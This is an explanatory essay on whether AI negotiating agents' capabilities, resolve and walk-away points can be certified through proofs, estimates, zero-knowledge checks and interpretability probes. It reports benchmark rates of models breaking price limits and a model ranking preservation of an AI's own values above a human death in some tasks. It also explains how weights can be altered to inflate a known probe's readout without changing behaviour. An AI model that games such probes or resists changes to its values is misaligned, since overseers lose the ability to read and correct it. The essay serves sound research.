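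The argument fails if the information can come from somewhere else. If the harness includes a disk or a tool that fetches files, the count must include everything on the disk and every file the tool can fetch. If the prompt can change from block to block, it can contain the block that the network has to return. Even a fixed prompt adds its length to the 8 billion bits.

The file must also be random, because a network can store ordinary text in compressed form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and a network that reproduces the file, together with the code that runs it, is such a program. But Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed system of axioms there is a constant such that the system cannot prove that any particular file's complexity exceeds it. B therefore cannot prove that a file won't compress just by examining it, and has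 to know how the file was generated.

Counting also limits how much an agent can reveal in a negotiation. An agent that sends 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most about 15,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes, however much it knows (leaving aside what the timing of its messages might convey).

Counting is much less useful for proving limits on what a network can compute. To prove that a network can't break B's encryption by computing alone, we would have to show that the task needs more computation than the network performs. In 1949, Claude Shannon used counting to show that most functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n logic gates, but his argument doesn't identify any of them. Nobody has proved a lower bound much above 3n gates for any specific function in NP. For a 2,048-bit input, that is a little over 6,000 gates, while a network with 7 billion weights performs billions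 of multiplications per token.

Cryptographers work around this gap by assuming, for instance, that factoring large numbers is hard. A proof that rests on such an assumption may satisfy B, since B relies on the same assumption whenever it encrypts anything. There is no comparable assumption about how hard it is to find a flaw in B's software.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

If proof is too strict, one could look for a weaker certificate. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The centre turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates lose no information, so each output comes from only one input.

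Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

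P says that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros, and a circuit is very unlikely to satisfy it by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2^−n. The chance that none does is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and the chance is about 10^−445. So a circuit that satisfies P presumably does so for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit satisfies P because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. According to the conjecture, the reason can always be written down briefly enough for V to check.

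Checking P is coNP-hard. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few researchers believe. The 1% leeway makes the conjecture plausible but weakens the certificate. The centre gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit that has P, and it can't distinguish these circuits from the rest, so it will accept the rest too. A counterpart who trusted V on circuits of this kind would be wrong about 63% of the time.

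The conjecture is in doubt. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under one extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible value, though this increases the running time. Its author suspects the conjecture is false, but notes that refuting it would also prove that P and NP differ, one of the hardest open problems in computer science. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, although someone might still find a V that seems to work.

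The conjecture concerns circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a first step towards a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a rare property might not be surprising. They found that, with suitable settings, the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function (the operation each neuron applies, such as ReLU) is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

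Plain ReLU fails this test because its average is positive. Two unrelated inputs enter a layer with correlation 0 and leave it with correlation 1/π, about 0.32, and after many layers the network treats all inputs alike. Subtracting a constant from ReLU fixes this, and tanh already has zero average. In place of P, Dunbar and Aaronson propose the property that no input in a given set makes every output negative. Their derivation drops small terms and, for most activation functions, requires width to grow exponentially with depth. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but write that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

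### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center's other line of work produces heuristic explanations, which offer a best guess instead of certainty. The guess assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, so it changes if someone points out more.

One of the centre's examples is a small circuit with 8 inputs that always outputs TRUE, which can be proved by checking all 256 inputs. A quicker explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This makes the result less surprising but doesn't prove it. Further study shows that the circuit's bottom half computes the negation of its top half, which completes a proof because anything OR its negation is TRUE. In a trained network, the search for structure might find only something like the OR gate explanation, which supports a good guess but isn't a proof.

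For the max-of-four transformers, a heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, because it approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst case for them.

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has measured its estimates against random testing. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the principle that every architecture should have an estimator that takes the weights and a short explanation of their structure, and predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same computing time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it may not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. If it runs 100 inputs, each gives 1, and it has no other evidence of structure, it must estimate the average over all n-bit inputs as 100/2^n, because it has no information about the others.

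This approach is most appealing for rare events. Suppose an agent causes a disaster only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure shows that they are independent. The estimated probability of a disaster is then 10^−18, and finding one by testing would take about 10^18 runs.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of one kind of network without running it on any input. The network is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a stack of layers in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer transforms it. It tracks averages, variances, correlations and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs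 from the normal one. For random weights and a width of n, the best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if the depth is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and the accuracy required is high enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests its estimation method on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 330,000 weights. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because the researchers had not tuned it for their hardware. It sometimes came within 30% of the true value for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives estimates for other random problems, such as the number of solutions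 of random logical formulas.

All this applies to networks with random weights, which cannot do anything useful. Training creates the departures from the normal distribution that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center had made progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of its researchers, says that nobody there fully understands even one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

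### Why a counterpart can refuse an estimate

The centre designed these methods for a developer who wants to know the truth about its own model. B's position is different, because A chooses the weights, supplies the explanation and gains if the estimate is low.

The theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns an average over random networks. If the average squared error is ε², then at most 1% of random networks have an error above 10ε. That would satisfy B if the two parties had drawn the weights from a joint seed, as they can draw test tasks. But A commits to a particular trained network, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this network has an error above 10ε. The no-coincidence conjecture has the same weakness, because V rejects 99% of random circuits but A can search for a bad one that V accepts.

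B also has to trust the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, the centre accepts that the estimator may be unable to check what the explanation asserts. For instance, training might have searched through many candidates and picked an unlucky one, and the explanation can only state that this happened. Checking would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the weights, which is a factor in the billions for a network with 7 billion weights.

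An explanation may also leave something out, because someone can hide behaviour in the weights from any efficient examiner. The 2026 overview concedes that mechanistic analysis is hopeless in the worst case if the weights have been disguised in this way. The centre proposes watching the training process as it happens, which a developer can do with its own model, but B would need A's permission to watch A's training.

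A and B also cannot solve this by writing the estimator into a zero-knowledge proof. The proof would show that the estimator returned 10^−18 when run on the committed weights and A's explanation, but not that the true rate is anywhere near 10^−18. B may still treat the estimate as evidence, particularly if A had little opportunity to tamper with the weights, but B could also reject it without making a logical error. With a valid certificate, by contrast, B can dispute only the formal statement, the checker or the cryptography.

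### Checking a certificate in zero knowledge

Once A has a certificate, it can prove in zero knowledge that a public checking program accepts the committed weights and the certificate together as proof of S, while keeping both secret.

The checking program for a bound-propagation certificate recomputes the limits in every case. Each case takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, so proving a certificate with 10,000 cases takes about as much as tens of thousands of runs.

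For a compact proof, Q holds for all weights, so it need not be kept secret to protect them, and the zero-knowledge proof only has to cover the run of C. ZKTorch's time for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 implies a speed of very roughly 5 million operations a second. At that speed, the cubic proof would take about six seconds and brute force about ten months. However, anyone who reads C and Q learns something about how the network works, such as that it attends to larger numbers.

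Logical certificates are another option. A digital network and its harness are a finite circuit, so the claim "some message of at most n tokens makes the seller accept less than 50" translates into a long logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a message exists. To prove that no such message exists, A has to prove that the formula has no solution.

Resolution is a standard way to prove that a logical formula has no solution. From "x or y" and "not x or y", one can derive "y", since x is either true or false. If the formula also contains "not y", that is a contradiction, so the formula has no solution. In 2022, Ning Luo and colleagues showed how to prove in zero knowledge that one holds such a chain of steps. They encode each clause as a polynomial and check each step with polynomial arithmetic, and the verifier learns only the dimensions of the proof. They tried the method on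 standard benchmarks from program verification, including Linux device drivers, and one intended use was proving that a secret program is safe.

However, the chain may be far too long. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A short counting argument, like the one about the 2-gigabyte file, proves the same thing. So the length of a certificate depends on the language it is written in as well as on the network.

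Lean, the language behind the checkable mathematics that OpenAI released, can express counting arguments briefly. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, a system that proves in zero knowledge that someone has a Lean proof of a public statement. Within four and a half minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. A could use zkPi to hide Q. It would have to publish C and the theorem that C gives a valid bound for all weights, but could keep the reasoning private. If the theorem were instead about a particular network with 7 billion weights, its statement would be gigabytes long and would have to be public.

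## Resolve: whether willingness to bear costs is a property of the weights

Resolve can be certified only if it can be stated exactly, and it is not obvious that it can be. In Fearon's model, resolve enters through c = K/V, where K is the party's loss from a fight and V is the value it places on the stake. An outsider can often estimate K from things like legal fees or lost sales. V depends on what the party wants, and it is much less clear where to look for that in an AI agent.

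### Situation and disposition

Under the ratio K/V, resolve depends on the situation, and whoever has more at stake holds out longer. *Resolve in International Politics* (Kertzer 2016) adds the character of the people who decide, using their attitudes to time and risk, concern for honour and self-control to explain how they weigh the costs of fighting against those of backing down. Kertzer's abstract for a talk at UC Santa Barbara contrasts France, which stayed in the First World War after nearly a third of a million casualties at Verdun, with the United States, which halted its operations in Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in Mogadishu. France had far more at stake, but Kertzer argues that stakes alone do not explain such differences, and that resolve is an interaction between the stakes and the dispositions of whoever faces them.

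If we call France resolved because it kept fighting, we cannot then use its resolve to explain why it kept fighting. Kertzer (2019) therefore measured situations and dispositions separately from outcomes in a study of great-power interventions between 1946 and 2003, and reports that resolve still mattered. Others doubt that researchers can measure resolve well. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* questions whether one set of statistical tests captured the borrowed definition of resolve they were based on, which was how far a state will risk war to get what it wants.

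An AI agent has the same problem, and there are three things that "this agent is resolved" could mean.

| Candidate | What the claim would mean | How one might check it |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter of a utility function | The agent acts to get as much as possible of something, and V is large in that calculation | Infer V from its choices |
| A pattern of choices | The agent holds out at high cost in many different disputes | Run the disputes |
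| An internal representation | Some quantity inside the network tracks the value of the stake and drives the choice | Read the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output |

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. Clifton warns that some AI agents may instead follow a complicated set of decision rules that is hard to capture with a utility function. For such an agent, V would not exist, but the agent might still hold out.

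### Why choices do not reveal what the stake is worth

The case against proving resolve from an agent's behaviour has three premises:

1. How resolved a party is depends on V.
2. An agent's choices do not determine V, even for someone who knows what it would choose on every input.
3. Running the network, or proving something about its outputs, establishes only facts about its choices.

It follows that no proof about the network's outputs is a proof of its resolve.

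The second premise is the surprising one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supports it with an analysis of whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover R.

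Two agents are enough to show the difficulty:

- Agent 1 values the stake at 100 and counts every loss in full.
- Agent 2 values the stake at 20 and counts every loss at a fifth of its size.

Suppose each agent has a chance p = 0.6 of winning a fight that would cost it 10. Agent 1 expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it refuses any share below 0.5. Agent 2 expects 12 − 2 = 10, which is half of 20, so it also refuses any share below 0.5. They refuse the same shares for every other p and K too, because both refuse anything below p − K/100. But c is 0.1 for Agent 1 and 0.5 for Agent 2, and if Agent 2 counted its losses properly, it would accept a share as low as 0.1.

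Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. An agent that refuses every offer below 0.5 could therefore value the stake at 100, 0, or −100.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these contrived planners are among the simplest explanations of an agent's policy, so scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and "this agent wants nothing and just follows this policy" adds almost nothing to that minimum. An explanation with realistic wants and biases is longer. Reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner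 pursue the lowest score takes only a few extra lines, so an explanation in which the agent wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the sensible one. These results are only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about the agent's wants or reasoning that no observation can supply, such as "this agent counts its losses in full".

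V matters to a negotiator because B can see only a small part of an agent's policy, and knowing V would help B predict the choices it has not seen. If B knew both policies in full, and Agent 1 and Agent 2 made the same choices in every situation, B should make both the same offer, whatever they really want. The two agents also respond differently when their circumstances change. If A gives each of them a tool that adds up losses correctly, Agent 2's limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while Agent 1's stays the same.

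### How stable language models' choices are

B can treat resolve as a pattern of choices and set aside what the agent really wants. The pattern then has to hold in situations B has not tested, and researchers disagree about how far patterns in language models' choices extend to new situations.

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

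Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with a quarter if a model chose at random. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also calculated exchange rates between goods and found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Resolve is an exchange rate of this kind, between the stake and the losses a party would accept to get it.

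Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is a fairly weak test. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, by strengthening or weakening the feature that made it worth choosing. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 of these sets. They compared every version with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one.

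This happened in 59.5% of cases on average over 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared versions of the same outcome directly, they ranked them correctly 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not do consistently better, but models that reasoned before answering often did, as the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show.

| Model | Steady increase, reasoning off | Steady increase, reasoning on |
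|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A sequence fails this test if it has even one small dip in seven steps. By a looser measure, 77.2% of the sequences showed a statistically reliable trend. So these models respond to how much is at stake, but a counterpart that saw one hold out for a given stake could not be sure it would hold out for a slightly bigger one.

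A model's trade-offs also depend on the task in which the question is asked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which were asked the same questions either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes were broadly stable across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. If c varied by that factor, from 0.1 to about 0.25, the walk-away point of a party with a 60% chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to about 0.35.

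The most capable model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to the task. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

The results in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) seem to conflict with those of Trhlik and colleagues, but the two studies are mostly compatible, because what the model is doing matters more than how someone phrases the question. Huang and Diggans found that nine models with public weights gave stable preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products when the wording of the prompt or the order of options changed, and that the choice of model mattered more than the wording. Trhlik and colleagues also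 found that rewording alone did little. In a companion experiment on how one model ranked countries, paraphrasing caused a significant change in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the task did so in 22 of 60.

Wording seems to matter more when there is little basis for choosing. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which covers choices between things like numbers, names and cities, reports that the prompt can activate or suppress each preference. Prompts with decisive or judgmental words brought out stronger preferences than prompts with aesthetic or psychological ones. Trhlik and colleagues found the largest shifts where choices had the least objective basis, including trade-offs between harms. Deciding how much damage to accept for a disputed stake is a trade-off of that sort.

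None of these studies tested a model in a dispute where it had something to lose. They only asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, so the evidence is indirect. It still gives B good reason to test an agent in the setting where it will bargain. A bound from jointly drawn disputes may not hold when A's agent bargains within a long email thread or as part of a larger project.

### Looking inside the network

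The third premise was that proofs about a network's outputs establish only facts about its choices. But A also has the weights, and two networks that make identical choices can work differently inside. Perhaps A can tell from the internal structure which reading of the agent is correct.

Inspecting an agent's weights could refute the reading that it wants nothing and simply follows a rule. One network might store a long table of offers to refuse, while another computes p − K/V and compares it with the offer. Only the second contains anything that could reasonably be called V. Gross and colleagues showed with their max-of-four transformers that researchers can sometimes recover a small network's algorithm from its weights.

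Agents 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart. Suppose one network multiplies shares by 100 and subtracts K, and the other multiplies shares by 20 and subtracts K/5. The second result is always a fifth of the first. A ReLU network's outputs don't change if we divide one layer's values by five and multiply by five in the next layer, so these are the same calculation in different units. Whether Agent 2 underestimates its losses or just minds them less depends on what we count as a mistake, which we can't determine from the weights.

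Researchers usually use a linear probe to look for preferences inside a network. At each layer, the network represents its input as a list of numbers h. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient from a list w, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score, w · h + b. Researchers choose w and b so that the score matches something they already know, such as the utilities fitted to the model's choices, and then check the score on new inputs.

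Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded its choices, fitted utilities to them and trained a probe to predict those utilities. On tasks outside the training set, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Adding the probe's direction w to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracting it for the other raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task to about 99%, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. The same intervention did not work on Qwen.

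The readout also depended on the prompt. Gemma's default assistant scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When prompted to play an evil character, the same network scored them 1.15 points higher. Adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the model chose them more often. Gilg and colleagues add that several unrelated directions inside the network predict its preferences, so they don't claim that the preference direction they found is the only one.

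A near-perfect readout of patience also does not guarantee patient or even sensible choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines patience, one of the traits in Kertzer's account, in a small model, Qwen3-4B. A probe distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99.2% accuracy. The researchers then offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. The best commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so the failure may be limited to small models.

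Probe results can be fragile too. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes to tell which of two replies a person preferred. The paper's first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe, but a new measurement on the same model and data gave about 61%. Kirin also points out that a linear probe cannot determine whether a network scores each reply separately or only compares the two, because subtracting one reply's score from the other's gives the same result as scoring the difference between them.

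### What a readout could prove

Suppose A wants to use such a probe in a negotiation. A and B fix the probe's coefficients, the layer and the input, and A proves this statement in zero knowledge:

*I know weights with fingerprint h such that, on this input, the probe's readout is 2.3.*

This is a claim about a single run, and proving it takes no more work than proving one inference. But B wants to know about A's resolve, so B has to assume that a readout of 2.3 corresponds to a certain firmness. No proof about the weights can establish that assumption, and it can fail in several ways.

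If A chooses the probe, the readout is not evidence of A's resolve. For any single input, A can pick coefficients that give any readout, such as 2.3 or 230, unless the internal numbers are all zero. So B should insist on a probe trained by a public method on many inputs.

A can also change the network to raise the readout of a probe that it knows in advance. Suppose one layer passes on the list of numbers g, and the next layer begins by calculating M · g + d, where M and d are part of the weights. A changes the weights so that the first layer passes on g + s instead, for some fixed list s, and replaces d with d − M · s. The next layer then calculates M · (g + s) + d − M · s, which equals M · g + d. The network's outputs are unchanged apart from rounding, but the readout rises by w · s, which A can make as large as it likes. A does this before publishing the fingerprint, so every later proof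 is valid.

The remedy from the section on lower bounds also helps here. If A commits to the weights before the parties draw fresh disputes and train a new probe on them, the new probe's constant b adjusts for the shift. But the training labels are the network's own choices in those disputes, so the probe cannot separate Agent 1 from Agent 2 any better than the choices could. It can predict choices on inputs that nobody has run, but it does this well only when those inputs resemble the ones it was trained on.

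The bridging assumption will also probably weaken as people rely on it. Nobody currently gains when a language model scores high on Gilg and colleagues' probe, so the correlation between score and choice is an unintended by-product of training. If counterparts made better offers to agents with high scores, training agents on negotiation results would favour whatever raised the score. Training might make the agents firmer, but it could also raise the score without changing how firm they are, which would spare them the losses of a fight. The score would then be no more informative than the announcements in Fearon's model that carry no penalty, which every type of party makes.

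### The same weights for two principals

So far we have assumed that the resolve belongs to the network. But an agent usually bargains for a principal, the person or organisation it represents, and the principal bears the cost if talks fail.

Suppose a manufacturer and an investor each have a patent dispute with B. Either would have a 60% chance of winning in court, and a lawsuit would cost either of them 10. The manufacturer's products depend on the patent in its dispute, so that patent is worth 100 to it. The patent in the other dispute is worth only 20 to the investor. As fractions of these values, their walk-away points are therefore 0.5 and 0.1. Both rent the same network to negotiate for them, with identical weights and fingerprint.

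The statement "The party across the table has c = 0.1" is true when the manufacturer uses this network and false when the investor does, so it does not describe a property of the weights.

One reply is to publish the prompt as well, as the seller did with its cost. The manufacturer would write in its prompt that the patent is worth 100, and A could prove that the network refuses 0.4 with this prompt. But the investor can write the same sentence in its own prompt. The weights, the prompt and every output are then identical in the two cases, and only the principals differ. When the lawyers' bills arrive, the manufacturer keeps going, while the investor tells its agent to settle or takes over the talks itself.

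Someone could also train the network to refuse every share below 0.5, whatever its prompt says. That refusal would be a fact about the weights, and perhaps a provable one, but it would be a poor guide to the investor's resolve. The investor would rather take 0.3 than sue, so it would lose money by following the rule and could switch to a different network. The rule works as a commitment only if the investor cannot get out of it.

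The weights might contain something closer to Kertzer's dispositions, meaning the way an agent turns given stakes and costs into conduct. A can prove a claim about how the network behaves on average. The parties fix the weights and draw 1,000 disputes at random, each with its own p, K and V in the prompt, and A proves how often the network refuses offers below p − K/V and accepts offers above it. A high score would show that, in that setting, the network usually acts on the stakes it is given. The parties also have reason to fix the rest of the prompt, because Gilg and colleagues found that a few lines assigning the network a different character can reverse its preferences.

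Such a proof takes V as given, so B still has to find out what the stake is worth to the principal. Kertzer lists indicators that observers might use to judge a state's resolve, including its interests, past actions, costly signals and domestic politics. For a company, the equivalents are outside the network. In the patent disputes, B would learn more about V from the manufacturer's sales figures and earlier lawsuits than from the weights.

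## Walk-away points: limits in the network and limits in the code around it

A principal's walk-away point follows from its situation. Suppose A is selling a machine to B, another buyer has offered 55, and switching to that buyer would cost A 5. A should leave rather than take less than 50 from B. The rival offer and the switching cost are not in the weights of the network that negotiates for A, so the figure of 50 is not in them either.

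"Walk-away point" can also mean the lowest price at which A's agent would actually sell. Once the parties fix the prompt and the rest of the harness, the weights determine this number, and it need not be 50. An agent that knows both figures might still sell for 45 because it subtracted incorrectly or because B persuaded it.

### What a threshold requires

Let prices be whole numbers from 0 to 100. The simplest description of a seller's agent would be a single threshold, such as accepting 70 or more and refusing anything less. This description is accurate only if an agent that accepts one price also accepts every higher price. That needs checking, because the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested often did not choose an option more readily as it became more attractive.

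The threshold must also stay the same whatever the buyer writes and whatever happened earlier in the talks. A sensible seller's threshold would change. If B truthfully reports that the rival buyer has gone bankrupt, A has lost its alternative and its agent should accept less. An agent that ignores such news is easy to describe but bargains badly, while one that responds to it can be fooled by a false report.

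With random sampling, the same agent may accept a price of 65 in one run and refuse it in the next, so the parties need a rule for what counts as accepting a price. They could turn random sampling off, or count a price as accepted if the agent takes it in at least half of all runs.

Few agents are likely to have a threshold in this strict sense. A floor, the lowest price at which the agent sells in any conversation, is easier to define, and it exists even for an erratic agent as long as it sometimes sells. Let M be the set of all sequences of buyer messages with at most n tokens in total, and R the set of random numbers that the program may draw. Let S_W(m, r) be the price at which the agent with weights W sells when the buyer sends m and the random numbers are r, or infinity if it does not sell. The claim that the floor is at least 70 is

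∀m ∈ M, ∀r ∈ R: S_W(m, r) ≥ 70

Each m is the buyer's side of a whole conversation, so the formula covers every history. The seller's messages don't appear in it because W, m and r determine them.

If random choice is on, this claim is false for almost every language model, because for any price, some unlikely sequence of draws leads to a sale at that price. A can either switch random choice off, which leaves only one r, or claim only that, for every m, the chance of a sale below 70 is at most ε. If the buyer can keep starting new conversations, ε must be very small.

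### One run against every conversation

"The agent would accept 60" is an existential claim, so one run proves it. A could give a zero-knowledge proof of that run, or B could point to a past deal the agent made with the same weights and prompt. "The agent never accepts less than 70" covers every conversation, so the number of cases to check depends on what B may send.

| What the buyer may send | Cases to check, with random choice off |
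|---|---|
| One price and no text | 70 |
| Up to five prices, one after another, and no text | about 7.4 billion |
| 1,000 tokens of text | about 10^4699 |

If B can only name one price, A can prove its claim by running the network on every price from 0 to 69. A could also check every input in the second row if the network is small. If B can send free text, there are too many possible inputs to check, so A would need a certificate of a kind that works only for some networks.

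A seller gains if it can prove that its agent never accepts a low price, but this is hard to prove. One low sale proves the opposite and hurts the seller. If B would pay up to 80 and learns that A's agent has sold at 60, B has little reason to offer more than 60. With capabilities, one successful run helped the party that wanted to look strong, but no single run can prove that a seller's agent is firm. A can show a thousand refusals, but B has a motive to look for an untried message that gets a lower price and keep it secret until the real talks begin.

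A seller sometimes wants to prove that it would accept a low price. If buyer B can pay at most 65, believes that seller A's floor is 80 and is about to leave, A would benefit from correcting B's belief. But a proof that A accepts 60 reveals more than it needs to, since B only has to learn that there is a price both would accept.

### How often language models break their limits

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models keep to limits stated in their prompts. Nine models bargained over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller knew the wholesale cost and had instructions not to sell below it. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and had instructions not to exceed it.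 Talks lasted at most 30 rounds.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models in 1,800 negotiations each, with random choice switched off. The opponent was a program with known rules, and a language model only put its moves into words. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. A negotiation counted as a critical violation if the agent went past its own limit or the allowed price range, or made an invalid move.

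In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights to bargain as a seller with three buyers at once. Its reward was the share of the possible profit that it earned, 0 if the talks failed, or −1 if it offered or accepted a price below its cost or broke certain other rules.

| Limit | Lowest rate of violations | Highest rate of violations |
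|---|---|---|
| Buyers' budgets, Zhu and colleagues | 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Sellers' wholesale costs, Zhu and colleagues | 0.31% (o4-mini) | 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Critical violations, Zhang and colleagues | 0% (seven models) | 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Seller's cost, Liu and colleagues | about 0.5% (after 12 of 72 training steps) | about 25% (before training) |

Zhu and colleagues used models that are now old, and the newer ones in *TERMS-Bench* did much better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, concludes that a model's capability determines how reliably it avoids contracts that leave it worse off than no deal. That fits the weak results of the smallest models, but capability doesn't fully explain the violations. GPT-4o-mini had no critical violations in *TERMS-Bench*, while the much stronger Grok 4.20 had them in 1.5% of its negotiations.

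GPT-4o-mini's clean record is less impressive because it closed only 52.2% of the possible deals, while 11 of the other 12 models closed at least 97%. An agent that refuses every deal satisfies any claim of the form "never sells below 70", so B will also want proof that the agent sells at some price B could pay. One run is enough to prove this.

Seven models had no violations, but this does not prove that their violation rate is zero. By the 3/n rule, no violations in 1,800 negotiations gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.17%, or one in 600. The bound applies only to opponents like the program in the test. Some versions of that program bargained hard and used pressuring language, but none searched for a message that would make the agent give in.

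Violations were also more common under pressure. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, no buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. When the budget was below the wholesale cost, most sellers sold at a loss more often than at other budgets, and Qwen2.5-7B did so almost 18.5% of the time. o4-mini sold at a loss only in that condition, so testing it only on easier negotiations would have revealed no sales below cost.

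### How far the other side's words move the price

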